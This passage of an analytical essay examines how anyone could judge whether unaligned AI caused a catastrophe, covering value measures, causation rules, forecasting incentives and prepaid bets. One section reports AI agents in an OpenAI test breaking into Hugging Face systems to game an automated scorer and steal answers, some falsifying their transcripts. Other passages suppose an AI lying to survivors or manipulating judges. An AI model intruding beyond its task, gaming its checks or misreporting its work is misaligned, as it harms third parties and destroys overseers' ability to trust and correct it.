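Yudkowsky's criterion gives a less obvious result. Let $h$ be the share of resources that people hold. Let $e$ be the value that people get from each unit of resources, as a fraction of the value from the best possible use, and let $a$ be the same fraction for the AIs. If value rises in proportion to resources, the fraction of attainable value that the whole future achieves is

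$$V = h\,e + (1-h)\,a$$

With $h$ at one millionth, people can contribute at most 0.0001% of the attainable value, even if they use every star perfectly, so the total is almost exactly $a$. If the AIs' projects are worth nothing, the future falls short of the 20% threshold by a factor of at least 200,000. If they are worth a quarter as much as the best possible use, the future reaches 25% and is okay, and it would still be okay if people had received only a trillionth of the resources.

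The formula depends on the assumption that twice the resources are worth twice as much, which many people don't believe. One of Yudkowsky's readers felt that going from extinction to a millionth of the universe was a bigger improvement than from a millionth to a fifth. Another replied, in effect, that this depends on your viewpoint, because someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who could exist will think a millionth far worse than a fifth, even if they would personally be happy to live in that future.

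Because of this disagreement, two adjudicators who agree on the facts can reach opposite verdicts. Suppose people keep a millionth of the resources, the AIs' projects are worth nothing, and each doubling of people's resources adds only 8% to the value of the future. Going from a millionth of the resources to all of them takes about 20 doublings, which together multiply the value by a little under five. A millionth of the resources is then worth about 22% of the maximum, so the outcome is okay. An adjudicator would have to choose between this rule and the proportional one, and no measurement could show which was right.

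The result is even stranger on Soares and Bensinger's scale, where this future could get the same label as one in which the AIs killed everyone and filled the universe with worthless objects. If the AIs' share is worthless and value is proportional to resources, the future is worse than Pretty Good, and so some kind of "meh", unless people's lives are roughly a million times better than fairly happy lives in 2022. A thousand galaxies of people would have an enormous amount of conscious experience by ordinary standards, but very little compared with what the reachable universe could hold. An adjudicator who focused on the proportion would call this future Unconscious Meh.

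The two futures waste almost the same amount of the cosmos, but they are very different for the people alive when the AIs arrive. One number can't represent both concerns, which is presumably why Yudkowsky added a separate condition about existing humans.

### What an AI's own projects might be worth

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered when an unaligned AI might be morally valuable. He pointed out that a future run by AIs could be good because the AIs share our preferences, or because they have different preferences and flourish on their own terms, in which case we might be glad for them. Christiano rejected the view that we should be happy with any AI successor regardless of its preferences. But he thought that some unaligned AIs might be good successors and that it was important to work out which.

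If he is right, an unaligned AI could still produce something of value. One of the reasons listed in Yudkowsky's market for an okay outcome is that nobody could align the AI, but its strange motivations lead it to fill the universe with cheerful, conscious life while existing humans do well. Traders gave this option 3% of the probability of all the okay outcomes. Manifold would not resolve the market to this option if careful alignment work had produced the result.

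Soares thinks a happy accident of this kind is very unlikely. He would welcome successors to humanity whose values baffle us, as children have always baffled their parents, but by default he expects a universe full of "molecular squiggles", tiny structures that happen to satisfy whatever goals came out of training. He would expect a better outcome from a randomly chosen alien species, because aliens that evolved among kin and neighbours might have come to care about one another, as humans did. He sees no reason why training AI to be capable would produce the same concern.

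Yudkowsky uses "paperclips" to stand for any result that would not seem wonderful even from the most welcoming point of view. In a comment on Aaronson and Barak's essay, he explained that he never meant that an AI must have one simple goal. It could have thousands of desires, with perhaps 90% of them easy to satisfy and the rest requiring all the nearby galaxies.

Barak doubted that AIs would want to use up everything, since humans have increasingly learned to conserve species and habitats, and any intelligent system that can't predict the distant future has reasons to be careful with what it might later need. If he is right, people might end up with far more than a millionth, and the value of the AIs' projects would matter less to the total. An observer could gather evidence for or against his view by watching whether the AIs kept expanding, but this would not show whether their projects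 were worth anything.

Soares answers the suspicion that he is simply favouring his own species by saying that caring about strange minds is itself a human value, and that it doesn't require approving of whatever those minds do. In one of his examples, ant-like aliens are about to wipe out a gentler species called Fuzzies. A good cosmopolitan would try to protect the Fuzzies, and would not care less about them as a compromise with the ants. Soares also denies that there is an objective standard that anyone could appeal to instead. If he is right, an adjudicator has to judge by somebody's values, and the AIs might sincerely reach the opposite verdict by their own.

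How much value humans would achieve is just as uncertain. In work published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future without any catastrophe might still fall far short of the best one. They think a very good future is hard to achieve because one serious moral mistake can waste most of its value. For example, people might create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them badly without realising that the minds could suffer.

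A future could fall below Yudkowsky's threshold even if humans are in charge, nobody has died, and a visitor from 2026 might think it was paradise. Suppose that its value is the product of five factors, such as how well people treat digital minds and how well they divide up space, so that a failure in any one spoils the rest. If humanity gets each of them 70% right, the result is $0.7^5$, or about 17% of the maximum, which is below the threshold.

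A test based only on whether resources produce most of their possible value would therefore count many human-run futures as failures. To measure the harm done by AI, an adjudicator would have to compare the value AIs get from resources with the value people would have got if they had kept control of them, which nobody can observe. If people would have achieved 17% of the possible value and the AIs achieve 15%, AI has done little harm on this measure.

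### Measuring energy and matter

Astronomers could measure some forms of resource use without making value judgements. If AIs surrounded stars with structures that collected their light, the stars would look dimmer and the structures would give off heat. Observers with opposite moral views could agree on how many stars the AIs had enclosed and how much energy the structures were collecting. With good records of who controlled each structure, they could also estimate the human share, $h$.

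Observers couldn't tell what AIs were using energy for from the amount they used. A planet-sized computer could draw the same power whether it was simulating billions of happy lives or calculating digits of pi. Low energy use would be just as hard to interpret, because AIs that left a galaxy untouched might be protecting its life, saving its fuel for later, or ignoring it.

Soares expects that an unaligned AI's universe would be much simpler and more uniform than one shaped by evolved creatures. Investigators could test this by sampling what the AIs had made in a thousand randomly chosen star systems and checking whether they all contained the same tiny structure. If they did, and the structure was inert, almost everyone would agree that the AIs had wasted the matter. This is probably the clearest case in which a physical measure could replace a value judgement.

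Uniform matter is weaker evidence if the structures are parts of a computer. Two data centres can have identical chips even if one runs a hospital's systems and the other sends spam. The team would need to read the software, and might not understand programs written by superhuman AIs. Complexity alone would also be a poor sign of value, since a heap of random rubble is harder to describe exactly than a row of houses.

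### Testing for conscious experience

Many people would say that the happy simulation is worth more than the digits of pi because somebody experiences it, so an adjudicator might ask whether the AIs' projects contain conscious beings. Soares and Bensinger give the two kinds of "meh" different names for this reason. Soares thinks that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

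There is no agreed way to check whether an AI is conscious. Soares uses an imaginary time machine to show why intelligent behaviour doesn't prove consciousness. The machine tries random series of actions, resetting the universe after each failure, until the outcome it was built to detect occurs. To anyone in the universe that finally remains, its actions would look brilliantly planned, even though it doesn't plan, learn or think. People also tend to see minds where there are none, and can imagine rich mental lives for stick figures in a comic strip. A convincing conversation with an AI would therefore be weak evidence that it felt anything. Soares himself has only an incomplete theory of consciousness, and others may reasonably reject his 90% figure.

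Even a perfect detector of consciousness would not show how good the future was. Conscious beings can suffer, so a galaxy of prisoners in constant pain would pass. Soares thinks that conscious aliens could produce some of the worst futures as well as some of the best. The rule would have to cover how the beings felt, and would then need a way to weigh one creature's joy against another's misery.

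If people prosper on a millionth of the resources, the detector would find consciousness in the human galaxies whatever the AIs were doing elsewhere. This future would therefore pass a test that required only some conscious life. If the AIs felt nothing, it would fail a test that required conscious life in half of all settled galaxies, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

Consciousness may not be what matters most. Soares thinks it is important, but he finds it plausible that humanity, on reflection, would prefer a universe with a strange race of unfeeling crystals that had a fascinating history to one without them. If so, a detector that correctly found no experience in the crystals would lead the adjudicator to the wrong conclusion about their value.

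### Asking people whether they approve

The remaining option is to find out whether people endorse the result instead of measuring its value directly. An adjudicator could hold a vote or appoint a panel. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023), for instance, mentions a "resolution council" that could settle otherwise unresolvable questions by subjective judgement. People with different values can still check the record of a vote.

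The outcome would depend on who could vote. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is a market on what experts in 2100 will think the correct estimate of AI risk was in 2023. Its creator plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences, and counts non-biological successors as "humanity" if humans voluntarily became them. If a similar panel judged how the AIs had divided the universe, some of its members might be the AIs that had kept almost everything. Excluding them would seem fairer to the humans, but it would assume that the AIs' interests don't matter, which is part of what the panel would have to decide.

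A vote restricted to humans has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show why people approve. In the thousand galaxies, 95% of people might approve because they have thought carefully and are content, because AIs wrote their schoolbooks, or because they see no point in resenting something they can't change. Requiring approval *on reflection* is meant to exclude the last two reasons. But nobody has a procedure for deciding when people have reflected enough, and the advisers best able to help them think would probably be AIs.

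A poll held before any takeover would avoid this problem. Researchers could describe a hundred futures to a large random sample of people today and ask which ones they would consider catastrophes. An adjudicator would later find the description that best matched the world and report how people had answered. AIs could not alter those answers afterwards, provided the file survived, and the adjudicator's own values would matter much less.

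This would lock in today's opinions, which may be wrong. People polled in 1700 might have been untroubled by slavery and horrified by some freedoms that their descendants value. The descriptions would also have to specify what the AIs were doing. "People prosper on a millionth of the universe, and the rest is full of machines that feel nothing" would probably get a different answer from "People prosper on a millionth of the universe, and the rest is full of joyful minds". An adjudicator outside one of the AIs' galaxies might be unable to tell which description was true.

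## How could the catastrophe be traced to unaligned AI?

An adjudicator who is sure that humanity has lost its future still has to decide whether unaligned AI was responsible. Phrases such as "due to AI" combine three questions: whether AI caused the outcome, whether the AI was unaligned, and whether anyone intended it.

Suppose a pandemic kills everyone. If a cult used an AI system to design the virus, AI helped cause the extinction, but people intended it and the system did what its users wanted. If the system made and released the virus because people were obstructing its goals, it was unaligned, and no human intended the deaths. If a system running a vaccine factory mixed up two labels and shipped the live virus, AI caused the extinction by mistake, rather than because it had the wrong goals.

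Whether an AI counts as aligned also depends on whose wishes it is supposed to follow. If the cult's own engineers train a system to want everyone dead, it is aligned with its makers' wishes but not with those of almost everyone else. If the cult instead tricks a commercial system into helping, the system does what its users want but not what its makers want. A rule could avoid most of these disputes by counting a case as misuse whenever the people directing the AI wanted the deaths. Without such a rule, an AI weapon that did what its operators wanted could count as unaligned.

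### Three rules of cause

A criterion could count AI as the cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without it, which lawyers call a *but-for* test. It could require AI to be the *immediate* cause, so that AI systems themselves release the virus or fire the missiles. Or it could require AI to be the *main* cause, contributing more than any other factor. The result depends on which rule is used in three cases that people often count among the dangers of AI.

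| Case | But-for cause? | Immediate cause? | Main cause? | Was the AI unaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People release a pathogen that they designed with AI | Yes, if they lacked the skill to do it alone | No | Disputed | No, if it did as they asked |
| Two countries destroy each other in a war over AI development | Probably | No, if people fire the missiles | Disputed | Not necessarily, and it may not exist yet |
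| A dictator stays in power for ever with obedient AI police | Yes, if human police would have rebelled | Partly, since AI makes the arrests | Disputed | No |

Under the but-for rule, all three could count as catastrophes caused by AI, although none requires an AI with goals of its own. The human intentions also differ, in that the people with the pathogen wanted mass death and the dictator wanted permanent rule, but the leaders who started the war may have expected to win it.

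Requiring AI to be the immediate cause excludes the pathogen and the war. But it also excludes cases where an unaligned AI acts through people, for example by blackmailing a technician into releasing a virus. This is a serious gap, because an AI without robots would need human help for almost anything physical.

The main-cause rule often gives no answer. The pathogen required a design, a laboratory and somebody willing to release it. If any one of these had been missing, nobody would have died, so there is no obvious way to assign the AI a percentage of the responsibility. An adjudicator would probably choose the cause that seemed most blameworthy.

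The but-for rule is at least factual, but its result depends on what "without AI" means. Suppose three companies are about to lose control of similar systems, and the first system to escape takes over the world. If its makers had deleted it, the next one would have taken over a month later. The takeover would have happened without that particular system but not without any AI, so a sensible rule would refer to AI in general.

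An adjudicator may also have to settle for a probability. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is $r_0$ in a world without AI and $r_1$ in a world with it. If such a pandemic happens, the chance that it would not have happened without AI is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

provided that AI prevents none of the pandemics that would have happened anyway. If AI raised the chance from 0.2% to 1%, the answer is 80%. But once everyone has AI, nobody can observe $r_0$, and records of what the culprits knew before they used it would be better evidence.

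### How existing questions treat cause

Metaculus asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The question opened in 2018 and closes in 2100. When 384 people had answered, their collective forecast was 30%, with a spread from 10% to 67%. The forecast was later 25%, based on answers from 468 people.

In engineering, a failure mode is a way something can go wrong. The vaccine factory's mistake fits that definition well. An AI that designs a virus at a cult's request does what the cult wants, though its makers' safeguards have failed. An AI that seizes power may work very well in every respect except that it has the wrong goals. Two forecasters could therefore give different answers because one counts misuse as a failure mode and the other doesn't.

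Causes can also overlap. A single pandemic could count as both a biological and an AI catastrophe. A commenter on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* noted that forecasts for separate causes are not mutually exclusive, because a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 could precede a biological one in 2060.

Some users have tried to write more specific prediction markets. *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* is decided by the disaster's "primary cause", as judged by a consensus of authoritative sources, and has no verdict without that consensus. Its possible answers include misalignment and the unintended consequences of an AI's autonomous decisions, but the same event could fit both.

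Another such market, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause...*, covers events that kill at least a million people. The AI must have acted in ways its operators could not reasonably have predicted, and incidents in which they knew of the risks and ignored them don't count. This excludes ordinary negligence, but it could also exclude the catastrophe that people fear most. Staff at AI companies have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. If one of those companies built such an AI anyway and it did so, an adjudicator could rule that the operators had known the risk and that the deaths didn't count.

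Rosenberg and colleagues asked in their main question whether AI would "cause" an existential catastrophe, without requiring the AI to be unaligned. In their survey of wider outcomes, they distinguished more carefully between extinction that AI causes intentionally, extinction it causes unintentionally, and extinction through misuse, and they worded the outcomes to avoid overlap.

The survey's list of outcomes still has a gap. In the researchers' summary, a 50% fall in population counts only if misalignment causes it. Very low well-being counts whether the cause is misalignment, an accident or misuse, but only if at least half the population remains. If generals used obedient AI weapons to kill 60% of humanity, the result would apparently fit none of the outcomes.

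Separating intentional from unintentional extinction also requires evidence of the AI's goals. Suppose an AI covers the world's farmland with solar panels, knowing that everyone will starve but not caring. Some people would call the extinction intentional and others a side effect. This distinction hardly matters for a test of unaligned AI, because people would reject the AI's goal in either case. The term "unintentional" is a bigger problem because it could also include the vaccine factory, where the AI had the right goals but made a mistake.

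### Greenblatt's condition about successors

Greenblatt, who had described five takeovers that people survive, added a condition to the idea that the definition should cover AI control of resources and power. The AIs in control must either never have been meant as humanity's successors, or have been meant as successors but be importantly misaligned. They would be importantly misaligned if, for example, the group that appointed them would later think it much better if the AIs had been better aligned or the group had kept control itself. He called the definition's complexity unfortunate but necessary.

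Without this condition, a test of who holds power would treat a successful handover as a catastrophe. Suppose that after a century of debate people choose to leave the future to digital descendants, who then do everything their makers hoped for. Biological humans would have given up control, but Greenblatt counts humanity's chosen successors as human even if they aren't biological.

An observer could often check whether anyone meant the AIs to take over. A treaty, a law or a referendum would be good evidence of a deliberate handover. If none could be found, anyone who claimed that the handover was deliberate would bear the burden of proof. In a gradual loss of control, a government might approve every small transfer of power, such as delegating tax collection, without ever deciding that AIs should rule, so those approvals alone would not show that it intended a handover.

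The word "group" is a bigger problem. Ten company directors could install their AI as ruler of the world and have no regrets, even if eight billion other people were horrified. In Greenblatt's example, the AI may be perfectly aligned with the people who appointed it. Humans would then have used AI to seize power, and a test for unaligned AI should probably exclude that case, even if it was an existential catastrophe.

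Regret is even harder to observe than intention. The people who made the appointment may be dead. If they are alive, the AI may control what they read, choose who advises them, or punish complaints. It might also prevent them from learning how the alternative would have gone. Greenblatt's wording refers to what the group *would* think, so an adjudicator doesn't have to accept what its members say, but then has to guess what they would say if nobody had influenced them.

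People's contentment after a handover of power to an AI is weak evidence that it went well, since a manipulative AI might produce as much of it as a good one would. Widespread regret is stronger evidence that the handover went badly, because an AI that shapes opinion has a reason to prevent regret, but it isn't conclusive, because a rival AI could stir up regret about a good ruler.

Comparing people with different amounts of contact with the AI might help. If 70% of those who rarely use it regret the handover and only 5% of its daily users do, the AI may have changed the daily users' minds. But people who avoid the AI may know less about its benefits, or may have avoided it because they already disliked it. Assigning contact at random would solve the second problem, but only if the AI allowed the experiment and left the comparison group alone.

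The people appointing an AI could also write down in advance what would make them regret the choice. They might specify that an AI has failed if it cancels elections or refuses to be replaced. An adjudicator could check whether either had happened without asking how anyone felt. Like answers to a poll taken before a takeover, this standard would be hard for an AI to alter later, but it would miss harms nobody had thought of.

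### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage was tiny compared with a catastrophe, but investigators had to answer the same three questions about cause, alignment and intention.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company based this on a log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed by running GLM-5.2, an AI model that anyone can download, on its own computers. It did not know which model had powered the agents, and supposed that an attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted downloadable one. Misuse was a reasonable guess from a log that recorded the agents' actions but not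 any instructions they had been given.

OpenAI identified itself as the source on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert notified OpenAI of suspicious activity on its own systems that seemed unrelated. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned it was responsible.

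OpenAI could have acted before the intrusion. On 27 June, its staff linked unusual activity to the cybersecurity test that later led to the intrusion, but decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

Identifying the motive took longer than identifying the culprit. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in a fuller reconstruction based on about 17,600 recovered actions; Schneier (2026) quotes the reconstruction at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have regarded this as cheating.

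Two reports of 26 August gave more detail, and they differ. OpenAI still described the agents as looking for solutions so that they could cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and wanted to make it look as if they had completed them properly. They also recognised that the intrusion was outside their task, contrary to the impression in July. (One of the three investigators was Greenblatt.)

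Both accounts support the conclusion that the agents' actions were misaligned. The instructions required the agents to solve each task in a specified way, which ruled out both stealing the answers and fooling the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The agents were the immediate cause of the intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI intended it. The agents intended to break in, but they do not seem to have aimed to harm Hugging Face.

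People also contributed to the outcome. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had unintentionally set tasks that may have had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software used in its public products. This is good evidence that the setup was a but-for cause alongside the models' own tendencies, but nobody could run such a comparison after an extinction.

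A motive does not explain where a tendency came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and expects that a full one could take weeks or months. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar cheating, but METR's August investigation did not cover whether training had reinforced the behaviour.

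### The records behind the finding

METR and Redwood relied mainly on a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR estimated that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of cases, agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, though the falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

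The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the period under investigation. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

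METR also had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion. The investigators checked samples of the agents' work and found errors but no lies, though they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

After a civilisational catastrophe, the transcripts would be the best evidence of motive, but also among the easiest to lose. OpenAI held them, so they might be lost if that one company's data centres were destroyed. An AI that controlled the data centres could also delete or rewrite the transcripts. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy that METR used, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the message board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages, but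 could not rule it out.

Hugging Face's log might also be lost if a catastrophe killed its staff and cut power to its servers. Matching the two companies' records depended on both having people who could contact each other. OpenAI had also encrypted the main model, and METR could not test it. If the catastrophe destroyed the key, nobody could examine that model's tendencies again.

Survivors might have the files but be unable to use them. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about a month to read a transcript of 5 million tokens, and more than a century to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. Survivors could read a sample, but it might not include the few messages that revealed an AI's motive. If they used an AI to search the rest, they would have to trust a system that might resemble the one under investigation.

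Every data centre might survive a bloodless takeover, but the AIs in power would decide what investigators could see. Developers could reduce this risk by regularly depositing instructions, training records and transcripts on write-once media with several outside institutions. These copies would be most useful if people survived with enough technology to read them.

Physical evidence may last longer than any of these records, but it mostly reveals the immediate cause. Surviving scientists might recover a virus from frozen bodies and recognise that it was engineered. They could not tell from the virus alone whether a cult had asked an AI to design it or an AI had made it for its own reasons.

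## Who could give the verdict, and how could forecasts be scored?

Even when the evidence is good, somebody has to examine it and announce an answer. Suppose a prediction site takes bets on whether AI will kill everyone before 1 January 2050. Anyone alive on that date could confirm that it hadn't happened, but if everyone had died, nobody would be left to judge the question or to pay or collect the winnings.

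Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observes that many of the most interesting AI questions resolve only when it is already too late. One example is whether a catastrophe will kill more than 5% of humanity. Plenty of people would be left to settle that question, though too late for the answer to help, whereas extinction would leave nobody to settle it.

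### Why points favour low forecasts

Forecasting sites use scoring rules to reward accuracy. Under a common one, the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability $q$ gets a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the true probability is $p$ expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability $q$ equals the believed probability $p$, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for reporting zero.

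Suppose the event is extinction and the forecaster cares only about scores they would live to receive. The first term disappears, because no one would be left to apply the penalty after extinction. The second term is smallest when $q$ is zero, so the forecaster does best by reporting zero, whether they think the probability of extinction is 1% or 99%.

Most of the outcomes in earlier sections would leave some people alive. Let $s$ be the chance that, after a "yes", the forecaster and the scoring system both still exist and the score still matters. The best report is then

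$$q^* = \frac{sp}{sp + 1 - p}$$

If the forecaster believes the probability is 20%, the best report is about 11% when $s$ is 50%, and 2.4% when $s$ is 10%. Since $s$ is lower for extinction than for a bloodless takeover, someone who thought the two equally likely would have reason to report a lower number for extinction.

Real forecasters have other motives. Many want to be useful or to look sensible, and some may exaggerate a danger to get people to act. So nobody can correct a published forecast by running the formula backwards. Even so, a high score on such a question can't show that a forecaster was honest or well informed.

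Good futures cause a similar problem. Sempere points out that forecasters have a reason to answer "no" when asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because a prize is worth less to people who are already unimaginably rich. Low forecasts also look better for a long time when a risk is real but rare. In Sempere's example, a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until then people who say roughly zero have the better record. The chance of getting through 30 years without it is about 55%, so a forecaster who correctly says 2% will probably spend a whole career ranked below someone who ignored the risk. People could correct the ranking after a pandemic, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction.

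### A named panel

The resolution council in Sempere's list of AI questions would settle them by its best judgement. For example, it would estimate how much the Chinese government spends on training AI, since China would probably not publish the figure. The council could answer some questions with a probability. If it thought there was a 70% chance that an AI had talked someone into committing a crime for the AI's own purposes, the question would resolve at 70%, and forecasters who had given a probability close to that would score well. This could suit a disputed loss of control, where a yes or no would hide the judges' doubts.

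Sempere is less sure about asking the council to estimate the risk of extinction or permanent takeover from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. The council might know no more than the forecasters, who would then only be predicting its opinion. A panel is most useful when it has evidence that the forecasters couldn't have had. If a government tried and failed to replace its AI systems in 2061, a panel meeting in 2062 would know far more than anyone who made a forecast in 2026.

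The organisers of an experimental council of AI researchers planned to start with at least five members from a range of organisations. Members would decide by majority vote and would not have to give reasons. These rules are sensible for judging whether somebody could have built an unbeatable Othello program, but they are weak protection against an AI that tries to secure a particular verdict, because it could bribe, threaten or impersonate members, or control what they read.

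Requiring unanimity for a "no" would make such an AI's task harder. Suppose an AI has lowered humanity's prospects and wants a nine-member panel to deny it, with a 60% chance of winning over each member. If the members are independent, it wins over a majority about 73% of the time, but all nine only about 1% of the time. The drawback is that the panel may also fail to agree on "no" when there has been no catastrophe. If each honest member has a 5% chance of wrongly seeing one, this happens about 37% of the time. The members also would not be independent if they all got their news from the same AI systems.

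The organisers could reduce these risks by having members meet in person, publish their reasons and use separate sources of information. These precautions might work against an AI with limited influence, but not against one that controlled the police and the press.

There also needs to be a rule for what to conclude if the panel never meets, since AI might have killed its members or the project might have run out of money. Counting this as a "yes" could record a catastrophe when only the funding had failed, while counting it as a "no" would give the wrong answer in the cases that matter most, where AI did kill the members.

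### Surviving humans

Any survivor could refute a claim of human extinction without expertise, because their own survival disproves it. Counting everyone else would be much harder. Villagers who had lost their radios might know that 300 people were alive nearby but not whether the world's population was 300 or 3 billion.

An AI could exploit this by telling an isolated group that they were the last people on Earth, or by showing them convincing video calls from cities that no longer existed. The survivors' best defence would be to go and look, as long as the AI let them travel. Deception would be harder if many groups could meet without using any machine the AI controlled. But if a takeover left people comfortable, most might see no reason to check.

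### AI systems built later

Another suggestion is to postpone the hardest questions until AI systems can answer them or help a human panel to do so. If AI goes well, AGI could make it much easier to work out what happened and why. Forecasters would then have to predict the opinion of a judge much smarter than they are. This is uncomfortable but not obviously impossible, since a student can often guess which of two essays a better-informed teacher will prefer.

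If the world survives, later judges could also reduce the bias towards zero by scoring old forecasts against an estimate of how great the danger had been, instead of treating survival as proof that there was no risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and the chance of catastrophe is 2% if it is easy and 38% if it is hard. An honest forecaster would say 20%, the average of the two.

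If humanity survives, the chance that AI was easy to control rises from 50% to about 61%. Judges who can tell whether it was easy will therefore announce a danger of about 16%, averaged across the surviving worlds. A forecaster who only wants the best score should report 16%, which is too low but much closer to the truth than zero. The bias disappears if the judges instead estimate the danger that the evidence supported when the forecast was made.

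An unaligned AI could lie, so its reassurance would be very weak evidence that humans are still in control. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that humans have lost control. Suppose also that a trustworthy AI says "no" 99% of the time when humans are in control, and that an untrustworthy AI in power says "no" 90% of the time. Hearing "no" should lower the observer's estimate only from 20% to 18.5%. A "yes" would be much more informative, but an AI that had taken power would rarely have a reason to admit it.

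Judges could partly address this by using AI systems that developers trained and stored before the suspected takeover, on computers that newer systems can't reach. They could also ask rival systems to look for errors in one another's verdicts, and accept only arguments that people can check. But even an honest old system would need evidence about the present, which the newer systems might control. This makes the approach more promising for judging a disputed accident while people are still in control than for deciding whether they have lost it.

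### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets on the end of the world can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid first when he made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before the start of 1 January 2030, Greenwich Mean Time. If the world does end, Yudkowsky has already had his winnings, so the bet needs a verdict only if somebody is alive to give it.

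The two men agreed that the world has not ended, and Caplan wins, if "there are still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". It counts as ended by unaligned AI if no such humans remain and an AGI outside human control is diverting the vast bulk of humanity's cosmic resources to things "of little humane value". A third party acceptable to both men decides any ambiguous case, giving most weight to what is happening to those resources, because that is what Yudkowsky cares about.

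| Situation at the start of 2030 | Has unaligned AI ended the world under the terms? |
|---|---|
| AI rules, but people live comfortably on Earth | No |
| AI has killed all but a few hundred people, who live on the surface | No |
| The only humans left are uploads | Depends on who controls the AGI and how it uses the resources |
| Someone deliberately used an obedient AGI to kill everyone | No, so Caplan wins |
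| Someone turned an AGI loose, and it killed everyone and wasted the resources | Yes |

In the fourth case, Caplan would win but couldn't collect. He wrote that, for this reason, he would happily have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

The terms also cover deception. The world counts as not ended if people still appear to be here and nothing resembling AGI is definitely known to have happened, even if an AGI might be fooling everyone. That rule is reasonable for a $200 debt, but a test for loss of control couldn't use it, because a secret takeover is one of the outcomes such a test is supposed to detect.

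Caplan has also acted as judge in one of his own bets. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if AI's effects on the world are dramatic enough by the end of 2044. One way to qualify is for world output to have at least quadrupled, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan decides whether this has plausibly happened. He can therefore ignore a misleading official statistic, and his public betting record gives him a reason to be fair. But the verdict depends on one man's judgement, so an AI could influence it by persuading only him.

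### What accepting such a bet implies

Someone who accepts a prepaid bet receives $P$ now and repays $R$ after $T$ years if the world survives. Let $r$ be the yearly interest rate after inflation and $p$ the person's probability that the world will end. The expected repayment is $(1-p)R$. By the deadline, $P$ is equivalent to $P(1+r)^T$ at that interest rate, so the person gains if

$$(1-p)R < P(1+r)^T \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{P(1+r)^T}{R}$$

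In the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet, $P$ is $100, $R$ is $200 and $T$ is about 13 years. With no interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he believes the chance of doom is above 50%. At 2% interest, $100 grows to about $129, and the break-even probability is 35%. At 5.5%, $100 grows to about $200, and the break-even probability falls to roughly zero. Caplan therefore described the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

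In a comment on Caplan's post, Yudkowsky warned that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong belief, so readers shouldn't infer that he put the chance above 35%. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky joked that he would exploit Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet on the world's survival. The stake was also small enough that the publicity alone might have justified the bet.

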